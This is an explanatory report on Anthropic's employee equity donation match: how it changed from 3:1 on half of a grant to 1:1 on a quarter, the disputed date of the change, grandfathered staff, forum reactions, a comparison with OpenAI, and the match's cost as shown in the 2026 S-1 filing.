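# Anthropic's cut to its employee equity donation match, and how it was reported

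## How the match worked before the change

Anthropic, the US artificial intelligence company that develops the Claude models, pays its staff partly in its own stock. Employees can pledge some of that stock to charity, and the company then adds more. For early staff, Anthropic added three shares for every share pledged, on up to half of the stock an employee had received. People who joined later get one share for every share pledged, on up to a quarter of their stock, according to the company's careers page, *Shape how AI meets the world*. Anthropic's value rose so fast that the pledged stock may be worth billions of dollars.

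### Stock as pay, and stock as a gift

An equity grant is company stock, or options to buy it at a fixed price, that an employee receives as pay. The employee earns it over time, commonly four years at technology companies, and usually forfeits the unearned part on leaving. In job ads such as *Benefits Partner (Contract)*, Anthropic divides pay into salary, equity and benefits, calls equity a major component for eligible roles, and says it aims to offer more equity than other companies of its size.

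Shares in a private company have no exchange or posted price, and employees' contracts usually forbid selling them without the company's consent. An employee can therefore own valuable shares for years without having the cash to buy a house or fund a charity. Employees get cash when the company lists its shares, is bought by another company, or organizes a sale itself. Transformer, a news site that covers AI, reported in *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* that Anthropic organized such a sale in February 2026, in which current and former employees could sell up to $6 billion of shares.

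The delay also affected charities, which needed money immediately while Anthropic employees held stock they could not sell. In *Proposal Anthropic equity swap* (2025), Manifund, an organization that helps donors fund charitable projects, proposed that outside donors with cash trade places with employees. The employees could then donate at once, and the outside donors would wait until the stock could be sold. By April 2025, Manifund had noted that Anthropic was not very interested and was working on a different arrangement built on donor-advised funds.

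A donor-advised fund is a charitable account. The donor irrevocably gives it money or stock and later recommends which charities should receive grants. The organization that runs the account owns the assets once they are given and can in principle refuse a recommendation. Daffy's *For the First Time, Companies Can Match Employee Giving* describes how one provider combines such an account with a company match. The employee contributes to the account and takes an immediate tax deduction, and the company deposits its match in the same account. Private stock stays there until a sale or listing turns it into cash, and only then can the employee direct the money to charities. Daffy is selling its own product, and Anthropic's arrangement may differ in its details, but any gift of private stock involves this wait. Pledge 1%'s *What is an equity pledge?*, written for companies that set aside shares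 for good causes, describes the same delay between giving the shares and having cash to donate.

The main reason to donate stock, rather than sell it when possible and donate the cash, is tax. Suppose an employee owns a share that cost $1 and is now worth $100. Selling it produces a gain of $99, and at the top US federal rate on long-held assets (23.8%), the tax is about $23.56. That leaves roughly $76 for the charity, before any state tax. If the employee donates the share itself, nobody pays tax on the gain, because the charity is exempt. The charity gets the full $100, and the employee can generally deduct $100 from taxable income rather than $76.

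If the donor has held the share for a year or less, the deduction is generally limited to what the share cost. A large gift of private stock needs a formal appraisal, and the law limits how much of one year's income such gifts can offset. A donor who pledges stock gets no deduction until they transfer it.

### The terms Anthropic advertised

The best evidence for the old terms comes from Anthropic's own job ads. Its ad for *Research Engineer, RSP Evaluations (Autonomy)* offered US employees "donation matching at a 3:1 ratio, up to 50% of your equity grant", and listed this first among the benefits, above health insurance and a retirement plan. The ad for *Research Engineer, Prompting* has the same wording. Neither ad is dated, but "RSP" refers to the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's rules for testing and containing its more dangerous models, which the company first published in September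 2023. Anthropic was therefore presumably still recruiting on the old terms after that.

The evidence for earlier years is second-hand and comes from the Effective Altruism Forum. Effective altruism, or EA, is a movement that urges people to give to whatever does the most good per dollar, and many of its members worry about the dangers of advanced AI. *Preparing for a Flush Future* (Anschell, 2026) mentioned a 3:1 match for early employees, and a reader asked for a source. The reply cited a comment under a 2022 forum post. That comment had copied the line about the match from Anthropic's job board. In *akrolsmir's shortform*, a Manifund staff member also remembered the ratio as 3:1 and cited a comment from February 2023. These could well be the same comment, since people keep commenting on old posts, so they should not be counted as independent evidence. The copied line matches the later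 job ads word for word, which is decent evidence that the ratio and the cap (the largest share of a grant that the company would match) did not change in between.

That line gives the ratio and the cap. All other details of the old program come from what employees and people who know them have written online.

Employees may have had to decide whether to pledge when they joined. One outside commenter understood that a new hire could commit up to 50% of their grant and Anthropic would match it. The reply under Anschell's post is consistent with this, since it describes people who joined and pledged while the 3:1 offer stood. Neither writer cites a company document. It is unclear whether someone who declined on joining could pledge a year later and still get the 3:1 match.

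An Anthropic employee wrote that they had made a legally binding pledge of half their equity to charity, the most that the match covered. The outside commenter also thought the pledges were binding, because they believed the stock had already moved into donor-advised funds, but they were not confident and asked for confirmation. That belief looks wrong for most of the stock. In what they called a rough estimate from 2026, another writer put the portion that the funds already owned at about 1%, with the rest only promised to them. The employee's statement and this estimate can both be true, because a promise to hand over stock can be binding before any stock moves. The pledges were most likely contracts to transfer stock later, but this is an inference from a few forum comments, and the wording of the pledge itself would settle it.

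According to Anschell, employees could get donations matched only if they went to 501(c)(3) organizations, the US tax category for ordinary charities. These can run clinics, do research and lobby a little, but they cannot campaign for candidates. 501(c)(4) groups can lobby without limit and do some election work, but donors cannot deduct gifts to them as charitable contributions. The restriction matters to people who think AI laws are the cause most worth funding. The employee with the binding pledge later wondered whether the pledge had been a mistake, because political giving might have been worth more than the tax advantages and the match combined.

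It is unclear whether Anthropic also kept a narrower list of approved charities. The post *What do we know about AI company employee giving?* (2026), whose author was raising money for a nonprofit called Evitable, asserts that AI companies match donations only to approved organizations. Someone replied that they knew of no such policy at Anthropic or OpenAI, but that Google had one, which covered any charity on a large donation platform, and capped its matches at $10,000. No one in the exchange produced a document. Anthropic's offer was unusual compared with Google's fixed cap, because a cap set as a percentage of an equity grant rises with the company's value.

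### What three for one did to a grant

An employee with a grant of 100 shares could have up to 50 of them matched. If the employee pledged 50, Anthropic would add 3 × 50 = 150 shares. Charity would receive 200 shares and the employee would keep 50, for a total of 250.

If an employee pledges a fraction *p* of a grant of *G* shares, and *p* is no more than one half, charity gets 4*pG* shares and the employee keeps (1 − *p*)*G*, for a total of (1 + 3*p*)*G*. The employee can give more than half, but the company doesn't match the excess.

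| Shares given, out of 100 | Company adds | Charity receives | Employee keeps | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 10 | 30 | 40 | 90 | 130 |
| 25 | 75 | 100 | 75 | 175 |
| 50 | 150 | 200 | 50 | 250 |
| 60 | 150 | 210 | 40 | 250 |

If an employee had 100 shares, donating the fiftieth sent four shares to charity, including the match, while donating the fifty-first sent only one. An employee who planned to give at all therefore had a strong reason to give exactly half, and a much weaker reason to give more.

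A former employee, referring to the case in the fourth row of the table, wrote that the match multiplied the amount of equity "2.5x" and that they had counted it as part of their pay. The arithmetic is right, but it adds the shares the employee keeps to the shares set aside for charity. The employee's own holding falls from 100 shares to 50. The other 200 can never return to them, though they keep a say in which charities benefit. The offer was worth nothing to someone with no interest in giving, but it quadrupled the gift of someone who already meant to give away half of their stock, at no further cost to them. That person would understandably weigh the match when comparing job offers.

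Manifund gave a similar example in dollars. If an employee contributes $25,000 of stock and Anthropic matches it three to one, the employee has $100,000 of stock to direct to a charity. The tax treatment makes the trade more favorable. If nearly all of the $25,000 were taxable gain, selling the stock would have left the employee about $19,000 after federal tax at the top rate. The employee therefore gives up $19,000 to direct $100,000, even before counting the deduction.

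The company contributes shares, which saves cash, but each share it issues for the match slightly reduces every other shareholder's percentage of the company. When Anthropic was small, promising stock was a cheap way to attract people who cared about charity. The same promise costs far more in dollars once the stock has multiplied in value.

### Why people outside the company cared

Anthropic builds the kind of AI system that many people concerned with AI safety think could end in disaster. Some of them supported the company all the same, and the donation match was part of the reason. One critic wrote that the publicly advertised 3:1 program had played a substantial role in winning outside support, because people expected it to commit a large fraction of the company's equity to charity. This is one person's account of what many others were thinking, and nobody seems to have surveyed them.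 It is plausible, though. If Anthropic was going to get rich from AI, better that much of the money should go to malaria nets and safety research. (Whether the company later kept its word became a dispute in its own right.)

Charities also stood to receive a lot of money. When Anthropic was rumored to be raising funds at a valuation of $60 billion, forum member akrolsmir estimated that its employees would donate about $90 million a year from their own shares. The estimate assumed that a fifth of employees would donate a fifth of their equity over four years, and applied some further discounts. A 1:1 match would raise the total to $180 million a year, and a 3:1 match to $360 million. Another forum member called the assumption about donors very optimistic. These figures could easily be off by a large factor, but for the same pledges, a 3:1 match would still give charities twice as much in total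 as a 1:1 match.

Outside donors began to plan around the money before it existed. In *Front-Load Giving Because of Anthropic Donors?* (2025), Kaufman concluded that he should probably donate more that year, because a dollar given to EA causes then would probably go a lot further than one given a few years later, when Anthropic's staff might be funding the same things. He acknowledged that the company might fail or take a long time to go public, and that its employees might want to fund other things. Anschell argued that if money was about to become plentiful, people should found and staff organizations able to use it, and that taking a well-paid job in order to donate would matter less.

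Some people also worried that nonprofits that examine AI companies could come to depend on donations from the staff of a company they examine. Transformer reported that METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, takes no money from AI companies or their executives and had turned down donations to protect its impartiality. Several other safety nonprofits, it reported, had published no policy on gifts from AI company employees. The employee with the binding pledge conceded that having charitable money depend on Anthropic's success was still a source of bias, though they thought it a small one compared with the influence of friends and colleagues.

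### The founders' pledge is a different promise

Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. This pledge is separate from the employee match, though people sometimes confuse the two. Fore (2026), in *Anthropic’s billionaire cofounders are giving away 80% of their wealth*, reports that the founders made their own commitment and that other employees separately committed shares that the company says it will match. The founders' 80% is a share of their whole fortune, while the match applied to at most half of an equity grant. The pledge is a personal promise that does not depend on a company contribution, and by one second-hand account it is not legally binding.

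Whether the founders could also use the match is less certain. One participant in the discussion with akrolsmir would have been surprised if they could. If they were eligible, akrolsmir calculated, Anthropic might have had to contribute stock worth 1.5 times everything the founders owned, because it would have matched half of their holdings at three shares for one. A later forum commenter wrote that the co-founders were not eligible, but gave no source.

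## What changed, when, and for whom

### The new terms

Anthropic now offers new hires a match "at a 1:1 ratio, up to 25% of your equity grant", according to its careers page. Previously, the ratio was 3:1 and the cap was half of the grant.

Under the old terms, an employee with 100 shares could pledge 50, Anthropic would add 150, and charity would receive 200. Under the new terms, if the same employee pledges 25, Anthropic adds 25 and charity receives 50. The most that Anthropic will contribute has therefore fallen by a factor of six, from 150 shares to 25. The largest fully matched gift has fallen by a factor of four, from 200 shares to 50, because it includes the employee's own pledge, which only halved.

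Anthropic used to match donations 3 to 1 on up to half of an employee's equity grant, so it added at most 1.5 times the grant in shares. It now matches 1 to 1 on up to a quarter of the grant, so it adds at most 0.25 times the grant. The lower ratio reduced this maximum by a factor of three and the lower cap by a factor of two. For an employee who pledges exactly up to the cap, the total going to charity, including the employee's own shares, fell from 2 times the grant to 0.5 times, with the lower ratio and the lower cap each halving it.

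Most people won't pledge exactly up to the cap, and for them the split is different. This table compares the old and new terms with two hypothetical programs, in each of which Anthropic changed only one of the numbers.

| Shares given, out of 100 | Charity receives, old terms | Only the ratio cut (1:1 up to 50%) | Only the cap cut (3:1 up to 25%) | Charity receives, new terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
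| 10 | 40 | 20 | 40 | 20 |
| 25 | 100 | 50 | 100 | 50 |
| 50 | 200 | 100 | 125 | 75 |
| 100 | 250 | 150 | 175 | 125 |

The lower cap only affects employees who give more than a quarter of their grant. For everyone else, the lower ratio halves what charity receives. If an employee gives 50 shares of a 100-share grant regardless of the match, charity gets 75 shares instead of 200. Cutting the ratio alone would have reduced the total by 100 shares, and cutting the cap alone would have reduced it by 75. These add up to more than the actual loss of 125 because the lower cap removes fewer matching shares once the ratio is lower.

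The change looks larger for an employee who wants to get a set number of shares to charity. For someone with a 100-share grant, getting 100 shares to charity meant donating 25 under the old terms and means donating 75 under the new ones. Donating the whole grant now sends 125 shares to charity, fewer than the 200 that donating half of it used to send.

The tax advantages of donating stock haven't changed. The employee in Manifund's $25,000 example still gives up about $19,000 in after-tax cash, but now directs $50,000 to charity instead of $100,000. The match is still generous by ordinary workplace standards, but employees who want to give a lot now have a reason to stop at a quarter of their stock, whereas the old terms encouraged them to go up to half. If some employees treat the cap as a suggested amount, lowering it could also reduce how much of their own stock they pledge.

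### Was it 2024 or 2025?

A reply under Anschell's forum post pointed to an article on the Longterm Wiki, a website that compiles information from other sources. The article dates the 3:1 match to 2021 through 2024 and the 1:1 match to 2025 onward.

TIME had already printed the new cap in 2024, which is a problem for the 2025 date. In *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei on Being an Underdog* (2024), the interviewer asked Amodei what he had set out to achieve with the company's culture. He started with the donation match, which he said tends to attract people who care about public benefit, because the stock grants look like a better deal to them. He gave no numbers, but TIME added in square brackets that employees could donate up to 25% of their equity to any charity and that Anthropic would match the donation.

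The interview took place in early May 2024, but TIME most likely published this version in late June, because its introduction mentions a Claude model released on June 20 and says Amodei was on the magazine's cover the month before. The editors could have written the bracketed note at any point in those weeks. The note is therefore good evidence that the 25% cap existed by about the end of June, but weaker evidence that it existed when Amodei was speaking.

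The note also leaves out the ratio. "Will match the donation" could describe a 3:1 match, though most readers would take it to mean one for one. If other descriptions of the program are right, the note is slightly wrong about the cap, because 25% is the most that the company will match, and employees can donate more than that.

The ratio and a more exact date come from LessWrong, a forum that covers AI risk among other topics. In *evhub's Shortform*, evhub, writing as a member of an Anthropic team that looks for safety mistakes the company might be making, asked readers what Anthropic should do differently. One person wanted the company to clarify what had happened to the 3:1 match. Another replied that it still applied to employees who had joined before "May/June-ish 2024", and that new joiners now got 1:1. The thread discusses a research paper from December 2024, so the reply came at least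 half a year after the change, which may be why the months are vague.

The reply's writer doesn't explain how they knew, but it was probably inside knowledge. The reply may not be independent of TIME, though. The writer mentions an interview with Amodei that the first person had linked, presumably TIME's, and could have worked out the date from it, since May and June are the months in which TIME conducted and probably published the interview. But the writer must have known some things that TIME didn't print, because the bracketed note has no ratio and no mention of different terms for earlier staff. They also cited the interview as agreeing with them, and nobody in the thread objected to the date.

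A former employee in the same thread, who left when Anthropic had perhaps 50 people, had gathered that the terms changed sometime after that. This only rules out the company's earliest days. The job ad for work on the Responsible Scaling Policy narrows the date further, because it offered the old terms and presumably dates from after September 2023. So even without the "May/June-ish" comment, the cap probably fell between September 2023 and the end of June 2024.

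The 2025 date could be partly right if Anthropic made the change in two steps, lowering the cap in 2024 and the ratio in 2025. Some employees would then have a 3:1 match on a quarter of their grant. No one has described such a group, and in the accounts that give both numbers, the two changed together.

More likely, outsiders first noticed the change in 2025. Around January 2025, a Manifund staff member looked at Anthropic's program for ideas while working out how Manifund should pay its own staff. They remembered a 3:1 match, found 1:1 on the careers page, and wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum that the program seemed to have been "recently pared down". Someone who later pieced together the history from public posts would find 3:1 in the older ones and 1:1 from January 2025, and could easily mistake the date the cut was noticed for the date it was made. Anthropic may also have been slow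 to update its website. Archived copies of the careers page from the second half of 2024 would show when the public wording changed, although new hires may have started getting different terms on another date.

Rounding could also explain some of the disagreement. "2021 to 2024" is a fair description of a match that closed to new hires in June 2024. The technology news site The Information reported that the old terms apply to staff who joined "in 2024 or earlier", according to an October 2026 summary. That wording is consistent with a mid-year change if read loosely, but taken literally it includes someone who joined in November 2024, which contradicts the LessWrong comment.

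The cutoff date matters for people who joined in the second half of 2024. For an engineer who started that September with a grant of 100 shares, Anthropic will add at most 25 shares to their donations if the cutoff was in May or June, and up to 150 if it was at the end of December. The accounts do not differ on the match for someone who joined in March 2024 or in March 2025.

Anthropic has since made the program's terms public in documents filed with its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated October 26. A company must file an S-1 with the US securities regulator before it can sell shares to the public there. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) cites those documents and reports a match of three for one for longer-tenured employees and one for one for newer ones, but gives no cutoff date. If the plan itself gives a date, that should outweigh all the evidence above. Until such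 a date is found, mid-2024 is the better answer, because TIME's note is the only evidence that certainly comes from 2024, and it is very hard to reconcile with a cap that wasn't lowered until 2025.

### Who keeps the old terms

People who joined Anthropic before the cut kept the 3:1 match on up to half of their equity.

The evidence that early employees kept their old terms is much better than the evidence for the date. In the thread that evhub started, one person confirmed it, writing "I have a 3:1 match". Elsewhere on LessWrong, an Anthropic employee who has helped colleagues plan their donations wrote that Anthropic matches fairly early staff three for one, on as much as half of their stock, and later staff one for one, on as much as a quarter. The employee who made a binding pledge of half their equity, and said this was the most the match covered, must also be on the old terms, because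 the new ones cover at most a quarter. All of these people had inside knowledge of the program, and their accounts agree with the ratios Canelakes took from the plan documents.

Neel Nanda, the former employee who had counted the match as part of his pay, said he would be very surprised if Anthropic had changed the terms for early staff, since cutting people's pay retroactively would violate a strong norm. His prediction was reasonable and turned out to be right, but it shouldn't count as another confirmation because he didn't claim to know what had happened.

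It is less clear what an employee had to do to qualify. The LessWrong comment about mid-2024 mentions only when people joined. The reply under Anschell's post describes people who "joined and pledged equity" while the 3:1 offer stood. Its example, someone who joined in 2022 and pledged half of their stock, qualifies either way. The difference would matter to a colleague who also joined in 2022 but pledged nothing until deciding in 2026 to start giving. If only the joining date matters, Anthropic adds three shares for each one they pledge, but if they also had to pledge before the change, it may add only one, or possibly none.

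The joining date seems more likely. The employee who helps colleagues with their plans divides the staff into early and later, with no mention of when anyone pledged, and Canelakes divides them in much the same way. The reply under Anschell's post is openly one person's understanding, and its example may just be the simplest case its writer could think of. (Canelakes's phrase "longer-tenured" could suggest that employees earn the better match by staying for long enough. Nothing else supports that reading. On the other accounts, someone who joined in 2025 will still have a 1:1 match in 2035.)

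It is also unclear whether early employees get the 3:1 match on stock they received later. Technology companies often give existing staff additional grants every year or so. A grant that an early employee received in 2026 would get the match if the old terms cover all of that employee's stock, but not if they cover only earlier grants. Employees described a match on up to half of "their equity", which suggests the old terms cover all of it, but they were writing short forum comments and probably weren't thinking about this case.

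The co-founders are reportedly ineligible for the match, so grandfathering would make no difference to them.

Grandfathering makes the overall effect of the cut much smaller than a factor of six. The forum commenter who called the co-founders ineligible also roughly estimated, with Claude's help, that early employees have orders of magnitude more equity than new hires. In an invented example, ten early employees have 1,000 shares each and ninety later ones have 100 each. If everyone pledged up to the cap, Anthropic would add 28,500 shares under the old terms and 4,750 under the new ones. If only the early employees kept the old terms, it would add 15,000 for them and 2,250 for the rest, or 17,250 in total. Nine out of ten employees would have the worse terms, but the largest possible match would fall by only about 40%.

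## How employees and outsiders reacted, and what reasons were given

Outsiders learned of the cut months later, more or less by accident, one from a magazine interview and another from the careers page. The main public argument about it is in a few short comments on LessWrong, probably from the winter of 2024–25.

### The argument on LessWrong

Evan Hubinger, who posts as evhub, asked for criticism and promised to read every reply, but said he probably wouldn't answer any, to avoid revealing anything private. People who raised the match there therefore couldn't count on an official answer.

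One critic replied with a long list of requests. The first was for Anthropic to clarify what it had committed to in its early years about not advancing the state of the art in AI. The last was for it to explain what had happened to the 3:1 match, because Amodei's interview with TIME suggested that the program was no longer as the company had advertised. The critic wanted Anthropic to state the terms publicly but did not ask it to restore the old ones.

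A former employee replied that, as far as they could gather, only later hires had lost the 3:1 match. They were sad about the change but thought people still had good reason to feel goodwill toward Anthropic because its founders had pledged much of their equity. The critic agreed that the goodwill would be justified if early staff still had the old match, but thought there was a nearly even chance that they had lost it too.

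Another commenter then said that staff who joined before mid-2024 had kept the match, and the critic thanked them. Neel Nanda (quite possibly the same former employee) argued that a retroactive pay cut would break a strong norm. The critic answered that Anthropic would presumably have negotiated such a cut with early staff, who could have agreed to it without any outsider knowing, but by then the critic accepted that the early match was still active.

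The critic has a good answer to Nanda, though. Suppose an engineer with 100 shares has pledged 50, so that Anthropic owes charity another 150. Anthropic could offer the engineer 20 extra shares to give up the match. An engineer who no longer wanted to give might well accept, and the company would save 130 shares. The deal would break no norm about pay, but charity would get 150 fewer shares. Nanda's argument protects employees from a cut they don't want, but it doesn't protect charities or outsiders who supported Anthropic because of the match, since neither group has a say in an employee's contract. There is no sign that Anthropic ever made such an offer.

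The argument about goodwill has a different weakness, because it relies on the founders' pledge and the critic was complaining about the match. It mostly holds if applied to early employees instead, since they own far more stock than later hires and kept the old terms. People who supported Anthropic in 2023 because its staff at the time would give away a lot of stock have lost nothing, though those who assumed every future hire would get the three-for-one match have lost something. That assumption was always optimistic, because a job ad is an offer to applicants and companies often change their benefits.

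Anthropic protected early staff, but that does not address the complaint about openness. The company had advertised the match in its job ads and does not appear to have announced the cut. The critic followed Anthropic closely enough to write a long list of its faults, but could not tell whether early staff had lost their match. Individuals answered that question in a comment thread. Employees may not have known how much they could disclose. One who has helped colleagues plan their donations wrote that the details varied a lot from person to person, and that they weren't sure which ones they could share publicly.

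The press coverage did little to clarify the cut either. In November 2025 The Verge, a technology news site, quoted the 1:1 match from the careers page and did not mention that earlier staff had a better one. A year later, the summary at the top of Canelakes's article mentioned "an employee match of up to 3-to-1". Someone who saw only those two lines would conclude that Anthropic had tripled its match.

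Later hires seem to have said nothing in public. They knew the terms when they took the job, so they had less to complain about, and current employees may also be reluctant to criticize their pay on a public forum.

### What Austin Chen thought was at stake

Austin Chen, who works at Manifund and posts as akrolsmir, noticed the lower match and asked whether anyone knew the reason for it and whether existing staff still had the old terms. Someone answered the question about existing staff with a link to the LessWrong thread, but nobody replied about the reason.

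His question came with the estimate of $90 million a year in donations before any match, which he built up like this:

| Assumption | Running total |
|---|---|
| Investors value Anthropic at $60 billion | $60 billion |
| Founders and employees own 30% of it | $18 billion |
| They have already earned half of that | $9 billion |
| A fifth of them donate | $1.8 billion |
| Each donor gives a fifth of their stock | $360 million |
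| They spread the gifts over four years | $90 million a year |

With the match, that becomes $180 million a year at 1:1 or $360 million at 3:1. Chen thought his assumptions were conservative.

The result depends a lot on whether founders can use the match. The first person to reply doubted that they could, and quoted a Forbes estimate that each of the seven co-founders would own more than 2% of the company, though the commenter didn't entirely trust that figure. Suppose the founders own 14 of Chen's 30 percentage points and give at the same rate as everyone else, but without a match. Then $42 million of the $90 million comes from founders and $48 million from employees. The yearly total is $138 million with a 1:1 match and $234 million with a 3:1 match, so the difference falls from $180 million a year to $96 million.

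Chen rejected the same person's objection that he was too optimistic about donors. He guessed that many people at Anthropic expected artificial general intelligence (AI about as capable as people in all areas) in less than four years. He also called the company the standard example of one founded by effective altruists. He offered an even-odds bet that donations of Anthropic stock would exceed $400 million over four years, not counting any match, which was slightly above his own estimate of $360 million.

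The objector replied that they expected far more than $400 million unless Anthropic lost over 85% of its value, because many of the founders would probably donate significantly. The objector also doubted that the founders still identified with effective altruism, since they never mentioned it in interviews and denied it when journalists asked. So both sides expected a large total but disagreed about how much of it would come from ordinary employees, the only people the match seems to cover.

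Chen's calculation leaves out the lower cap. This makes no difference if every donor gives exactly a fifth of their stock, which is below both the old cap and the new one. But the same $90 million could come from fewer people giving more. If 8% of employees each gave half of their stock, Anthropic would match only half of each gift under the new terms, and the yearly total would be $135 million instead of $180 million. Under the old terms, it would still be $360 million.

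He also didn't yet know that early staff had kept the old terms. In January 2025, anyone hired after the cut had worked at Anthropic for about eight months at most. On a four-year schedule they had earned no more than a sixth of their grants, and possibly nothing, since many technology companies make new staff wait a year before they earn any shares. Nearly all the employee stock in Chen's estimate therefore belonged to people with a 3:1 match. The cut would reduce donations only gradually, as later hires earned their shares.

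The valuation turned out to be Chen's least accurate assumption. Anthropic went public in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. That is 25 times Chen's figure. With the rest of his estimate unchanged, donations before any match would be $2.25 billion a year. This is probably too high, because selling new shares to investors reduces the percentage that founders and employees own, but it shows roughly how much more the terms of the match came to matter.

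### Possible reasons for the cut

Anthropic does not appear to have explained the cut in any job ad, interview or public comment. The plan documents it filed with its S-1 might give a reason, though such documents normally set out terms without explaining them. Amodei told TIME that the match attracts people who care about public benefit, which explains why the company would offer a match but not why it would shrink it. The explanations that follow are therefore guesses, though some evidence bears on them.

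Saving money is the obvious possible reason for the cut, but the cut saved money only on people Anthropic had not yet hired. Early employees, whose shares had risen most, kept the old terms, so the most expensive promises were unchanged. By October 2026 the expense of the match was news for investors. In *Anthropic’s Big Charity Bill for Shareholders*, Weinberg described the large sums about to reach nonprofits and what they would cost shareholders. But that article appeared more than two years after the cut, so it can't show what Anthropic's managers were thinking in 2024.

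A related explanation is dilution, the fall in existing holders' percentage when a company issues new shares. In a later forum discussion, someone guessed that employees owned 6% of Anthropic and thought this somewhat conservative. On that guess, if every employee pledged up to the cap, Anthropic would have to add stock equal to 9% of the company if all were on the old terms, or 1.5% if all were on the new ones. Few companies would expect everyone to pledge that much, but if the holders of just a fifth of the employee stock did, the figures would be 1.8% and 0.3%. An investor might reasonably care about that difference, though there is no public sign that any investor asked for the cut.

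At least by 2026, Anthropic was willing to give shares to charity. Pollard reported that it planned to put 5% of its shares into a new Anthropic Public Benefit Fund. The plan is only weak evidence against cost and dilution as reasons for cutting the match, because a company worth $1.5 trillion can afford gifts that it might have avoided two years earlier.

Anthropic's workforce also grew, from perhaps 50 people when the former employee on LessWrong left to about 3,000 by the time investors valued the company at $350 billion, according to the same forum discussion that guessed at employees' stock. A company that size employs many people who came for the work or the pay and have no particular plans to give. In another forum discussion, someone argued that early and senior staff were more likely to share effective altruism's outlook, and expected the proportion to be lower among recent hires.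 If that's right, a generous match would attract a smaller fraction of the people Anthropic wanted to hire than it once did, and more salary or stock might attract more of them.

This explanation is weak on its own, because an employee with no interest in charity pledges no shares and Anthropic then has none to match. A more varied workforce would make the old match cheaper per person, which is a reason to keep it. The explanation works better in combination with cost. A company that expects to hire thousands of people may not want to owe each of them up to one and a half times their grant, especially if it can recruit them without the promise. Anthropic kept the promises it had already made and made smaller ones from then on, which would be consistent with worry about growth, but also with wanting to cut a benefit for any other reason without angering its staff.

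### OpenAI's staff could not donate at all

Anthropic may also have felt little pressure from competitors to keep the old terms. OpenAI, Anthropic's closest rival, let employees donate equity in 2021 and 2022 and then stopped, according to Field (2025), in *OpenAI is finally letting employees donate their equity to charity*. In 2024, after staff sold about $1.5 billion of shares to SoftBank, OpenAI told them to expect a chance to donate soon, then postponed it indefinitely. In November 2025, it finally emailed current and former employees to say that those with eligible shares could donate.

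A source told Field that OpenAI was about 18 months late in keeping its promise. The source found this especially concerning because the company had used equity donation to attract recruits. (HR Grapevine's *OpenAI (finally) resumes program allowing staff to donate equity to charity* (2025) has much the same account, but it is based on Field's article and adds no independent evidence.)

The new round was also rushed. Employees had less time to decide than the 20 business days that US rules require when a company offers to buy back shares, and OpenAI strongly recommended that they consult a tax or financial adviser first. Some had fewer units left to donate because they got so little notice.

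The lack of notice could reduce how much charities received. In October, employees had been able to sell units for about $430 each. Someone who sold a unit then to donate the proceeds, not knowing that a donation round was coming, would have had about $328 left after federal tax at the top rate, if nearly all of the price was taxable gain. Donating the unit in November would have given charity about $483, which was its value by the time of the email.

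Field does not mention any match at OpenAI, and cites Anthropic's 1:1 match as what a rival offers. The terms that had disappointed people on LessWrong looked generous by comparison. OpenAI's delay also comes closer than Anthropic's cut to what Nanda thought would violate a norm. The delay affected existing employees, some of whom may have joined partly because they expected to be able to donate, while Anthropic's cut affected only people who had not yet accepted its offer.

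Pollard reported that many Anthropic employees also have to wait, until spring 2027, to sell or give away most of their shares. But they know roughly when the wait will end, whereas OpenAI's staff spent more than a year without a date.

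## What the 2026 stock market filing showed

The accounts that Anthropic had to publish before its November 2026 listing on the Nasdaq exchange put a dollar cost on the match.

### The cost so far

Some figures came out in October, from results Anthropic had shared with prospective investors. Weinberg reported a non-cash expense of more than $660 million for the six months from October 2025 to March 2026. Anthropic had contributed $540 million in 2025 and about $125 million in the first quarter of 2026. The total is about $665 million, so nearly all of the 2025 contributions seem to have fallen in the last three months of that year. This might be because donors often give in December to get that year's tax deduction.

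The cost then rose sharply. On November 2, Anthropic amended its S-1 to add results for July through September. It reported "$2.0 billion of non-cash charges related to our donation matching program" for those three months, as quoted in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). That is three times Weinberg's figure, which covered six months. Because the periods differ, the later figure neither confirms nor contradicts the earlier one.

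Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million that quarter on revenue of $17.0 billion. Without the match, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. The company also blamed the loss on $5.0 billion of computing power that it had rented at short notice.

The charge for April through June was probably much smaller. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) gives Anthropic's adjusted operating margin, which leaves out stock pay and the charitable charges, as 19% for that quarter and 15% for the next. On revenue of $11.6 billion, 19% is about $2.2 billion, which is $1.2 billion more than the operating profit Anthropic reported. Stock pay and the match together must roughly account for that gap. The same calculation for July through September gives a gap of $3.1 billion, of which the match was $2.0 billion and stock pay was presumably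 most of the rest. Unless stock pay was far lower in April through June, little of that quarter's $1.2 billion gap could have come from the match.

### How a gift of shares becomes a loss

When an employee donates shares, the total number of shares stays the same, but Anthropic creates new shares for the match. US accounting rules treat such a gift as an expense equal to the value of the shares. If Anthropic gives a charity three new shares worth $83 each, it records a $249 expense, which lowers its profit, and an equal increase in the capital contributed by shareholders. Its cash and other assets don't change.

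The other shareholders bear the cost of the match. Suppose a company worth $100,000 has 1,000 shares, so each is worth $100. An employee donates 10 of them and the company adds 30. There are now 1,030 shares in a company still worth $100,000, so each is worth about $97.09. Holders of the original 1,000 shares have lost about $2,913 between them, which is what the 30 new shares are worth. With a 1:1 match the company would add 10 shares, and the loss would be about $990.

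Companies that publish an adjusted profit usually argue that such charges use no cash and are a poor guide to the underlying business. Anthropic has a reasonable case for leaving out the match, because its size in any quarter depends on how much stock employees donate and on the share price, neither of which has much to do with the cost of running Claude. But the shareholders in the example still lost $2,913, and Anthropic will owe matching shares for years, so an investor valuing the stock should count those shares.

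The match has less effect on who controls the company. Pollard reported that Anthropic pays it in Class N stock. According to Anthropic's S-1, Class N shares have the same rights as the Class A shares it sells to the public, except that they carry no votes and generally convert to Class A when the holder sells or transfers them to an unaffiliated party. Other investors therefore own a smaller percentage of the company as soon as Anthropic issues the matching shares, but their voting power falls only when those shares convert. Even then the effect on control is small, because the co-founders hold a special share with 50.1% of the votes on most questions.

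### Who takes part

About half of Anthropic's staff take part in the program, according to Canelakes, who cites the plan documents that set the two match ratios, filed with the S-1 as Exhibit 10.7. (A plan document normally contains rules rather than participation rates, so the "half" may come from somewhere else in the filing.)

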